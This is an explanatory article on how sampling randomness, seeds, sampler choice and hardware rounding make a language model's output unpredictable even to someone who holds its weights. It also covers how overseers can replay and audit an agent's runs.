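# Sampling randomness as a hidden input to an AI model whose weights are known

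## What known weights settle and what they leave open

Sampling randomness is the element of chance in how a large language model produces text. The model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Most systems then pick one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. Anyone who has the weights and sees the whole input can compute the same probabilities, but the pick also depends on random numbers that they may never see.

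The difference between what the weights settle and what they leave open matters most when a model acts. For example, an AI purchasing agent, a language model connected to a company's email and ordering system, might accept a certain supplier's offer with probability 0.7. An observer can in principle calculate this probability from the weights. Whether the agent accepts today depends on a hidden input, which is anything that affects the output but that the observer does not see.

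### Five inputs to a run

A run of the model is a function with five arguments:

output = F(weights, context, settings, seed, machine state)

The context is all the text the model receives. It may include hidden instructions, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls, so two runs with the same visible request may have different contexts, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run. The settings govern how the program turns the model's scores into a choice. Weights and settings together make up the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The seed is the number from which the software computes all the random numbers it uses in sampling. Machine state covers the rest: the type of chip, the software version, the numerical precision, and the other requests the server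 is processing at the same time.

People easily overlook the machine a model runs on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) raises the question of whether "same input" should include the hardware, the low-level software and the mix of requests on the server. If it does, the server as a whole can be deterministic and still give a single user varying answers, because that user controls only one of the requests.

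### From context to text

The unit of text is the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For the current context the network computes a vector *h*, a list of numbers that condenses the context, and compares it with a stored vector *w*ᵢ for each token *i* in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is a constant that the model learned for that token. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

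*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The temperature, *T*, sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high.

Suppose the purchasing agent can choose between only two tokens, "accept" with a logit of 0.85 and "decline" with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, exp(0.85) is about 2.34 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability of "accept" is 2.34/3.34, or 0.70. That probability rises to 0.85 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at a temperature of 2. The weights are the same in all three cases, so an observer who knows the weights but not the temperature doesn't know the probabilities.

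The effect is larger for rare actions. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-support agent with four options, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

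Denial rises from roughly one case in a thousand to one in thirteen. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove improbable tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. An observer who knows these settings can rule out some tokens at a given step without knowing anything about the seed.

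The program now selects a token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one and needs no random number. Under sampling, it uses a random number and one of several algorithms to pick each token with its assigned probability, and the result is called the draw. The program appends the chosen token to the context, computes new logits, and repeats until the text ends. Each token alters the context for all later ones, so a single different draw can change the rest of the text. An agent can therefore escalate a case in one run and look up the order in another.

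Repeated sampling also makes the probability of a whole action much harder to compute than the probability of a single token. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens. If the purchasing agent answers in one word, its probability of accepting is a single number in the softmax output. If it first writes out its reasons, as many current models do, the 0.7 is the total probability of every chain of reasoning that ends in acceptance. The policy and the context still determine that total, but there are too many chains to add up one by one.

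### Why the same five inputs give the same text

No step in this loop has to be strictly random. The network's calculation is arithmetic, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is normally inactive once the model is in use. Hydari and Iqbal make the argument with two copies of a model that share the same weights, context, settings and generator state. Equal contexts give equal logits and therefore equal probabilities. Equal generator states give the same random number, which selects the same token from those probabilities. Both copies append that token, so their contexts are still equal, and both generators have advanced by the same amount. The next token must therefore match too, and by induction so must the whole text. The weakest premise is that equal contexts give exactly equal logits, because logits can also depend on the state of the machine.

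Machines with the same type of chip can run a model and get results that are identical to the last bit. *EigenAI* (2026), the developers' own account of a system for repeatable AI runs, describes a test in which two separate servers with Nvidia H100 chips processed a set of 1,000 prompts. For each run, the developers recorded a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the prompt, the logits and the tokens. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs. When they compared the H100 with an older chip, the A100, the logits differed by about one part in ten million. A difference that small rarely changes the text, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and everything after that token may then differ.

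Commercial services give weaker guarantees of reproducibility. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, collected thousands of responses from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and still found occasional divergences, concentrated at a small number of token positions. They name changing server load as the most common source of the numerical noise behind these divergences.

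### Pseudorandom numbers

The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) lists the time of execution, a number written into the source code, and the output of another program as possible sources of the seed. None of these is random in itself, but they work because the people who see the model's output normally have no record of them.

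In *Pseudorandom Generators*, Oded Goldreich (2008) treats randomness as relative to an observer's information and computing power. He illustrates this with a game in which Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses the result before it lands. If Bob guesses before the flip, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result, but he does no better because he cannot measure that motion accurately. Good instruments do not help if he cannot process their readings in time. With the instruments connected to a fast enough computer, he may improve his guess substantially. For the purchasing agent, the seed takes the place of the coin's motion. A provider (the party that runs the model) that records the seed can compute the draw, while for the supplier negotiating with the agent, the outcome still has a probability of 0.7.

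A strong generator's output is unpredictable even to someone who has all its code but not the seed. Goldreich's standard definition requires that no efficient procedure can tell the output from truly random numbers. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. Many everyday generators don't meet this standard because their designers wanted speed and output that looks evenly distributed. An observer who sees enough output from one of these generators may be able to predict the rest. A seed taken from the clock is weak because there are few candidates to try.

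### Code, odds and draw

An observer of the purchasing agent may have its code, which here means the weights and the program around them. With more computing, the observer can work out the odds, 0.7 against 0.3. To learn the draw, and so know that the agent will accept this offer, the observer also needs the random numbers. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call learning the odds mixed-strategy simulation, and learning which action the agent will take pure-strategy simulation. They assume that even someone with access to the code must spend resources to predict what it will do, whether by analysing it or by running a copy.

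In game theory, a pure strategy is a definite choice or, in longer games, a complete plan of definite choices. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed odds, like the agent's 0.7 and 0.3. A best response does at least as well as any other strategy against what the opponent is doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. Private information is anything relevant to the game that one player knows and another does not. The seed can be private information, and so can the highest price the company will pay. Private information like that price may make an agent's choices look random to outsiders even if the agent uses no random number, which is the subject of Harsanyi's purification theorem.

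The game of matching pennies shows what odds are worth to an opponent. In the version that Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, analyses, two players each choose Head or Tail. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because one player always wants to switch. Let *p* be the probability that player 1 chooses Head and *q* the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 then wins with probability

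*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q* + *p*(2*q* − 1)

If *q* is one half, player 1 wins half the time whatever *p* is. Her best response is always Head if *q* is larger and always Tail if it is smaller. But if she always plays one side, player 2 does best by always playing the other, which gives her a reason to switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability one half.

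If player 2 is a program that chooses Head with probability 0.7, an opponent who has worked out the odds always chooses Head, wins 70 per cent of the rounds and gains 40 cents a round on average. An opponent who knows each draw gains a dollar a round. If the program plays the equilibrium instead, an opponent gains nothing from knowing the odds but still gains a dollar a round from knowing the draw. Kovařík and colleagues give the same example with rock-paper-scissors, where it is useless to learn that a robot plays each move a third of the time, but an opponent who learns its next move can win every game. In pure conflicts like these, an agent's designer has good reason to choose the odds that make its weights least useful to an opponent.

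### Who predicts, and who has the weights

An overseer, such as a regulator or a company's safety team, is responsible for checking or limiting what an AI agent does. Much of this work concerns how often the agent behaves in a certain way. If a purchasing agent has one chance in 10,000 of placing an unauthorised order each time it runs, the overseer can expect about ten such orders over 100,000 runs without knowing the seed for each run. But an overseer investigating one bad order wants to reconstruct that run, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the context, the model's output, the tool results and the settings for this purpose. They also recommend checking consequential actions before the agent carries them out, which doesn't require predicting them.

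A counterpart that deals with the agent, such as the supplier, has its own interests and wants to choose its best response, which might be to hold stock for this buyer or lower the price. The agent's average behaviour over thousands of negotiations is of limited use for that choice, and a record of the random draw after the fact comes too late. The agent's owner may not want the supplier to predict the agent, since a supplier who knows that the agent will accept has no reason to offer a discount. Kovařík and colleagues note that an owner in a hostile relationship might deliberately make an agent hard to analyse, while one who wants to be trusted might make it easy to analyse or even subsidise the analysis.

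A model's developer has its weights, and the servers that run the model must have a copy too. Outside auditors can use a closed model's weights only as far as its developer allows. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes using deterministic decoding to extract an effectively verbatim copy of the first Harry Potter book from the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. The same prompt gave the same output on the hardware used.

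Those researchers ran the model themselves, so they controlled every input. A supplier who downloads the weights behind the purchasing agent does not have that control, because the agent runs on somebody else's server. Rinberg and colleagues cite performance differences between providers of identical open-weight models, which are consistent with providers formatting prompts differently or rounding the weights differently to save memory. The supplier's copy may therefore give slightly different odds from the one in use, and the provider still has the seed.

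## Replaying a model's choice from its random seed

Replaying a model's choice means running the calculation again with the same inputs and getting the same token. An overseer might replay the purchasing agent's run to find out whether an unauthorised order was an unlucky draw from the agent's normal policy or the result of a fault in the surrounding software. The overseer needs more than the seed, because two programs can start from the same seed and the same probabilities and still pick different tokens if they turn random numbers into choices differently.

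### What to record

A replay repeats the sampling loop one token at a time, using the same random numbers at each position as the original run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) specifies that before a provider and a verifier (the party that checks the run) can compare results, they must agree on the model and its weights, the numerical precision, the temperature, the top-k and top-p filters, and the seed. In practice, an overseer also needs the exact tokens, the position counter and the sampling algorithm.

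| Item to record | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Version and precision of the weights | The logits differ, and another token may win wherever two are close |
| Exact input and output tokens | The same text can correspond to several token sequences, each with its own logits |
| Temperature | The same random number selects a different token |
| Top-k and top-p, and when the program applies them | The sampler chooses from the wrong set of tokens |
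| Seed | The overseer has the odds but not the draw |
| Position counter | Random numbers meant for one token go to another |
| Sampling algorithm and software version | The same random numbers lead to a different choice |

For replaying a run, its text is a poor substitute for its tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, change between model versions. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, has a new one that produces about 30 per cent more tokens from the same text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Even if an overseer has the right tokenizer, the model sometimes builds a word from several short tokens where the tokenizer would use one long token. If the overseer then splits the text again, the network gets a context it didn't have in the original run, and every later position is off by one or more.

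The position counter matters because each token needs its own random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues describe a scheme that joins the seed to the token's position *i* and puts the pair through a hash function H. The result starts the generator G for that position:

random numbers at position *i* = G(H(seed, *i*))

With this scheme, an overseer can compute the random numbers for the 500th token without going through the first 499. If a program instead takes its numbers from one running sequence, the overseer has to know how many numbers each earlier step used. If several requests share the sequence, that count also depends on the other requests.

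The record should include the software version because programs do not always do what their settings suggest. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that blocked the most probable tokens during sampling and went unnoticed for weeks. It caused the model to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and make obvious syntax errors in code. Replaying those runs with a correct sampler would have produced different text, even with the same seed.

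### The inverse probability transform

Suppose the purchasing agent now has three options, "accept", "negotiate" and "decline", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The inverse probability transform lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. "Accept" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "negotiate" the stretch from there to 0.910, and "decline" the rest. The program generates a single random number *u*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. In symbols, it computes running totals and takes the first token whose total exceeds *u*:

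*C*ₜ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ

chosen token = the smallest *t* for which *C*ₜ > *u*

Each token's stretch is as long as its probability, so the token is chosen with that probability. If *u* is 0.70, the running total is still below *u* at "accept" and reaches it at "negotiate", so the agent negotiates.

The result depends on the order in which the program lists the tokens. In the reverse order, "decline" covers 0 to 0.090, "negotiate" covers 0.090 to 0.335, and "accept" covers 0.335 to 1, so the same *u* of 0.70 now makes the agent accept. The odds are the same in both orders, so nobody could detect the difference from the agent's average behaviour, but a replay with the wrong order can give the wrong answer. An overseer therefore has to know whether the program keeps the tokens in vocabulary order or sorts them by probability first.

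### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick uses a separate random number *u*ᵢ for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts each one into a noise value *g*ᵢ, adds it to the token's logit *z*ᵢ, and chooses the token with the highest total:

*g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ)

chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution. Most values lie between −1 and 3, but an occasional large one lets an improbable token win. In the purchasing example, random numbers of 0.405, 0.800 and 0.259 give noise of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.1 for "accept", 2.5 for "negotiate" and −0.3 for "decline", so the agent again negotiates. The temperature *T* scales the noise, so at a temperature of zero there is no noise and decoding is greedy.

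It isn't obvious that this procedure gives the softmax probabilities. One way to see it is to picture an alarm clock for each token. The quantity −ln *u*ᵢ behaves like the waiting time until a random event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Dividing it by exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) makes the clocks of tokens with high logits run faster. The token with the largest total is the one whose clock rings first, because

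*z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ = −ln[ (−ln *u*ᵢ) / exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ]

and the right-hand side is largest when the waiting time in the square brackets is shortest. For waiting times of this kind, the chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), the softmax formula.

Rinberg and colleagues write the rule with the logarithm of the probability in place of the logit. This gives the same choice, because log *p*ᵢ differs from *z*ᵢ/*T* by the same constant for every token. But their printed algorithm leaves out the logarithm and adds the noise to the probability itself. Copying that line would give probabilities of about 45, 30 and 25 per cent in the purchasing example instead of 67, 24 and 9.

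Programs use different samplers. Rinberg and colleagues report that Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, and Hugging Face's widely used software library both use the inverse probability transform. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users, uses the Gumbel-max trick. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern programs of that type do too, because the trick runs more efficiently on graphics chips. The chip can add noise to every logit in parallel, whereas the inverse probability transform needs running totals, which depend on one another. A seed recorded in Ollama therefore can't be used to replay the same choice in vLLM, even with identical weights and settings.

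### The same random numbers at another temperature

The agent negotiated under both samplers at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, with nothing else changed, it accepts under both.

| | Accept | Negotiate | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | |
| Running total, *u* = 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.910 | 1.000 | Negotiate |
| Logit plus noise | 2.10 | 2.50 | −0.30 | Negotiate |
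| Probability at temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | |
| Running total, *u* = 0.70 | 0.867 | 0.984 | 1.000 | Accept |
| Logit plus half the noise | 2.05 | 1.75 | −0.15 | Accept |

Temperature is thus also a hidden input. A supplier who knew the agent's weights, its context and every random number could still predict the wrong action by assuming the wrong temperature. The temperature at which the choice changes also depends on the sampler. With these random numbers, the choice switches from "accept" to "negotiate" at about 0.89 under the inverse probability transform and at about 0.71 under the Gumbel-max trick, so the two samplers disagree at 0.8.

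A filter can change the draw even when it removes neither the original choice nor the new one. Suppose the program runs at a temperature of 1 and applies top-k with *k* = 2, which removes "decline" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269. With *u* = 0.70, the inverse probability transform now picks "accept" instead of "negotiate". Under the Gumbel-max trick, the totals of 2.1 and 2.5 don't change, so the agent still negotiates.

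The order in which a program applies the temperature and the filters also matters. Karvonen and colleagues filter the logits before applying the temperature, while Rinberg and colleagues compute the probabilities at the chosen temperature and then filter. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, a program that filters first uses the probabilities at temperature 1, where "accept" alone falls short of 0.8, so "negotiate" stays in and has a 12 per cent chance. If the program applies the temperature first, "accept" already has a probability of 0.867 and is the only token left. A reader can't tell from a log entry of "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.8" which order the program used.

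### Asking what the model would have said

If the random numbers were recorded, an overseer can also ask what the model would have said to a different prompt. The model's choice depends on the logits, which the prompt affects, and the noise, which comes from the seed. The overseer changes the prompt, computes the new logits, and runs the sampler again with the old noise. This is called counterfactual token generation.

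Suppose an overseer suspects that the purchasing agent treats a supplier worse because of its name. Running the agent once under each name gives weak evidence. If its three possible actions have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, two independent runs of the same prompt agree only 51 per cent of the time, so the action would often change even if the name had no effect. If both runs use the same noise, equal logits give equal choices, so a change in the action must come from the change in the name, apart from small numerical errors.

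The counterfactual answer can also differ sharply from the probability under the new prompt. Suppose the earlier agent with two options, which accepts with probability 0.70, declined an offer, and that a lower price would have raised the logit for "accept" from 0.85 to 1.5 and the probability of accepting to 0.82. Because the agent declined and "accept" is listed first, its random number *u* was above 0.70. The lower price would have changed the outcome only if *u* was also below 0.82, which has a probability of 0.117/0.299, or 39 per cent. An overseer who has the seed knows *u* and can determine whether the agent would have accepted.

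With three or more options, the answer can depend on the sampler. A rewording that makes "decline" almost impossible and leaves the other two logits unchanged works like the top-k filter above. Under the inverse probability transform, it moves the agent from "negotiate" to "accept". It would be strange to attribute this switch to the rewording, since the odds between those two options have not changed. Under the Gumbel-max trick, the agent still chooses "negotiate", because its total remains higher than that of "accept". In general, under Gumbel-max the choice can move from token *a* to token *b* only if the new prompt raises the logit of *b* relative to that of *a*.

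This makes the Gumbel-max answers easier to interpret, but it doesn't make them true of a run that used the other sampler. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* raises a similar objection, that we cannot assume the model stays the same when the sampler is swapped. It proposes treating the output as truly random, so that a changed prompt gives a probability for each possible output rather than a single counterfactual answer. That seems the safer reading for a general claim about a model. An overseer auditing a particular run is in a better position, because the sampler is recorded and the replay can use the same one.

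The comparison is clearest at the first token that changes. After that, the two texts have different contexts, and the noise that selected the fortieth word of the original may select an unrelated word in the new version. If the position counter includes the prompt's tokens, adding one word to the prompt also shifts every random number in the answer. To keep the noise fixed, the counter has to start where the answer starts.

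Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment but kept the prompt and changed the machine. A provider generated text, and a verifier with the same seed worked out which token it would have chosen itself at each position. More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. The verifier fed the whole recorded output into the network at once instead of generating the text again, which is three to five times faster and stops one mismatch from altering the context for the next token.

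A replay from the beginning has no such protection. If exactly 98 per cent of tokens matched and the mismatches were independent, a 100-token answer would be identical only about 13 per cent of the time. The mismatches are a form of residual nondeterminism, the variation that remains when the weights, prompt, settings and seed are fixed.

### What commercial services expose

A customer of a commercial service can sometimes influence the sampling but never sees the random numbers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting for two of the company's models. Customers who sent the same request twice with the same seed could expect mostly identical text. Each response also included a system fingerprint, which identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced it. OpenAI expected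 to change that configuration a few times a year, and warned of a small chance that responses would differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint matched. Customers still could not compute the draw themselves, because OpenAI kept the weights and the sampler.

OpenAI's own demonstration suggests that the chance of getting different outputs was not so small. Five requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars, all with a seed of 123 and a temperature of 0, produced four different texts under the same system fingerprint. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so the variation probably came from small differences in the logits. OpenAI found these texts more alike than five unseeded ones, with an average distance of 0.045 instead of 0.114 on a numerical measure of how much texts differ. But the unseeded requests used a temperature of 0.7, and the lower temperature could explain the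 whole improvement.

Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, gives a fairer comparison. Every request asked for a story about how the universe began, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 50 tokens. Three requests without a seed gave three different openings. Of three requests with a seed of 42, two gave identical text. The other matched them for two sentences and the first word of the next, "This", then had "was" where they had "point", and differed from there. Microsoft warns that determinism isn't guaranteed, that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs generally vary more.

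OpenAI seems to be phasing out the seed setting. Other software can use the company's models through two main interfaces, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the older interface, recommends Responses for new projects and notes that the available settings differ between models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that Responses had no seed setting and that Chat Completions marked its own as deprecated. A reply in another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, confirmed that the seed still worked with GPT-4.1, but only through Chat Completions.

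This particularly affects agents, because since November 2026 OpenAI has offered GPT-6.2 through both interfaces but allowed it to call tools only through Responses. If the forum reports still hold, the developer of a tool-using agent on GPT-6.2 cannot set a seed. Temperature has also become less adjustable. A user checking the documentation at the launch of GPT-5 found that the o3, o4 and GPT-5 models returned an error for any temperature other than 1 (*GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*).

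Cohere, a smaller provider, still accepts a seed and tells customers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens. It does not promise that this will last, because a model update can make an old seed useless. To replay a run months later, an overseer would need the provider to keep the old model version as well as the seed.

Anthropic's sampling settings are temperature, top-k and top-p, but not a seed. Its earlier models accepted any temperature from 0 to 1, though Anthropic warned that even 0 would not make the results fully deterministic. Among its 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any request that sets one of the three to a non-default value. Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject such requests. In August, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the functions that send messages in its software kit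 for the Python programming language.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes the sampling settings it accepts for Anthropic's Fable models. For the June model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* allows a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1. For its September successor, *Claude Fable 5.1* allows a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both in the same request. Both settings are optional, and neither model supports top-k.

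These limits remove some uncertainty for a counterpart. A supplier who knows that the purchasing agent runs on one of these models also knows that the agent's owner has not adjusted the temperature. But the owner can no longer use greedy decoding to make the agent more predictable and has no seed to disclose.

Customers also lack some of the tokens. Fable 5 reasons in text before it answers, and Anthropic never returns the raw text, although customers can ask for a summary. That reasoning is part of the context for the final answer, so a customer's log of the run lacks much of what a replay would need. Customers can't restart a run from the middle either, because that would require sending the model the beginning of its own answer, which is known as prefilling. Fable 5 and its successor reject such requests, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

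Anthropic has also changed where the random numbers come from. European Union law now requires AI providers to mark generated text, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes its method. When several words would do, a secret key and a few of the preceding words determine which one the model picks, replacing an arbitrary random number generator. Anyone with the key can later test whether a text fits the choices the key would have produced. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covered models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 by December 2026, although six of the older ones may not carry it reliably if a customer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p.

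In a replay, the key takes the place of the seed, and the preceding words take the place of the position counter. It is less clear whether the key determines the whole draw. In Sebastian Raschka's account on his website, the key and the recent tokens produce a score for each candidate token, and the sampler then favors candidates with good scores, which leaves room for other random numbers. Without them, the same prompt would produce nearly the same answer every time. Anthropic must keep the key as long as it wants to detect the watermark, whereas a server can discard an ordinary seed as soon as it has answered. Anyone who obtained both the key and the weights could work out at least part of the draw, for past outputs and for future ones until the key changed.

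## Removing variation caused by hardware and server load

A replay with the right weights, prompt, settings and seed can still produce different output because of rounding, even at a temperature of 0. Chips round the result of every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order the program adds the numbers in. That order can change with the chip, the software and the server's load.

### Why the order of a sum matters

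Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by the engineer Horace He and colleagues, illustrates the resulting rounding with three-digit decimal numbers. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer that keeps only three digits stores it as 1,250.

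Floating-point addition is not associative. Because each result is rounded, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding in pairs, as (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4), gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

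Chips store numbers in binary, and the number of digits depends on the format. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 bits for the fraction, while BF16, a 16-bit format that many models run in, has 7. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In BF16, one order gives 1.0078 and the other gives exactly 1, while in FP32 both orders give the same total.

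A language model computes many long sums of products. Each logit, for example, is a sum with one term for every entry in the vector *h*, which usually has thousands of entries. An operation that combines many numbers into one is called a reduction. Graphics chips (GPUs) speed up reductions by dividing them among many cores, and the code that does this for one operation is called a kernel.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a kernel's division of work can depend on the number of requests. For example, a chip might have two cores, and each request might need the sum of four numbers. When there is one request, the kernel splits it between the cores and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When there are four, the kernel can keep both cores busy without splitting any request, so each core handles whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. With the numbers above,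 a request would get 1,010 if it were processed alone and 1,000 if it were processed with three others.

Servers process requests in batches to use the chip more efficiently, and the batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. A user's logits can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, but not on what those people write. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of requests often affected a result, but the tokens in neighbouring requests never did.

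### How a rounding difference changes the text

At a temperature of 0, a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same question. In the first, the next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75 per cent against 43.91 per cent for "have". In the second, it was "have", with 46.65 per cent against 46.64 per cent for "know". The gap between the two logits was about 0.125 smaller in the second run. That is one rounding step for a BF16 number between 16 and 32, so a single rounding difference in the logits could account for the change.

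At higher temperatures, whether rounding changes the choice also depends on the random number. If rounding moves the end of the purchasing agent's stretch for "accept" from 0.665 to 0.664, the choice under the inverse probability transform changes only when *u* falls between those two values, which happens on average once in a thousand draws. Under the Gumbel-max trick, the choice changes only when the two highest totals are nearly tied.

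After the first changed token, the two runs have different contexts. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 requests run one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B with the same requests run on a server receiving six per second. The two versions of each 512-token answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

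### Thread timing or batch size

There are two competing explanations of why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the chip's threads, the streams of instructions it runs side by side, writing that "parallel operations across multiple threads can yield different results based on execution order". On this account, the order depends on which thread finishes first, so repeating a run exactly could give a different result.

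He and colleagues quote this passage and argue that it misses the main cause. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results. Thread timing affects a sum only if the kernel uses atomic adds, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. According to He and colleagues, calculating logits from a context normally involves none. They blame a lack of batch invariance, the property that a request produces exactly the same numbers however many other requests the server processes with it. When they multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

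In their main experiment, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variety must have come from later near-ties, since those 992 texts agreed at this point and no text appeared more than 78 times. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

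Changing the kernels removed all the variation, which is strong evidence for the batch explanation. Yuan and colleagues are right that rounding and near-ties cause the problem, and that more precise number formats reduce it. But they compared different machines and batch sizes, not exact repeats on one machine, so their results do not show that thread timing contributes.

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran exact repeats, fixing the GPU model, software, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size. The results were almost always identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Qwen3 8B gave different probabilities from run to run with one kernel for such weights, which used atomic adds, but identical probabilities with another kernel. So the thread explanation is correct for a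 few kernels, and an overseer who finds that exact repeats differ should look for atomic adds.

Servers often store intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when a later request begins the same way, which can also change the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran every request alone and found that this reuse could still change the output, because the server then computed fewer of the request's tokens at once. He and colleagues account for this with an attention kernel, the code for the step where the model draws on earlier tokens, that adds in the same order however the server divides the text.

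### How much accuracy varies

Yuan and colleagues measured the practical effect on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, in 12 configurations that covered every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across these configurations on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 10 bits for the fraction.

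| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |

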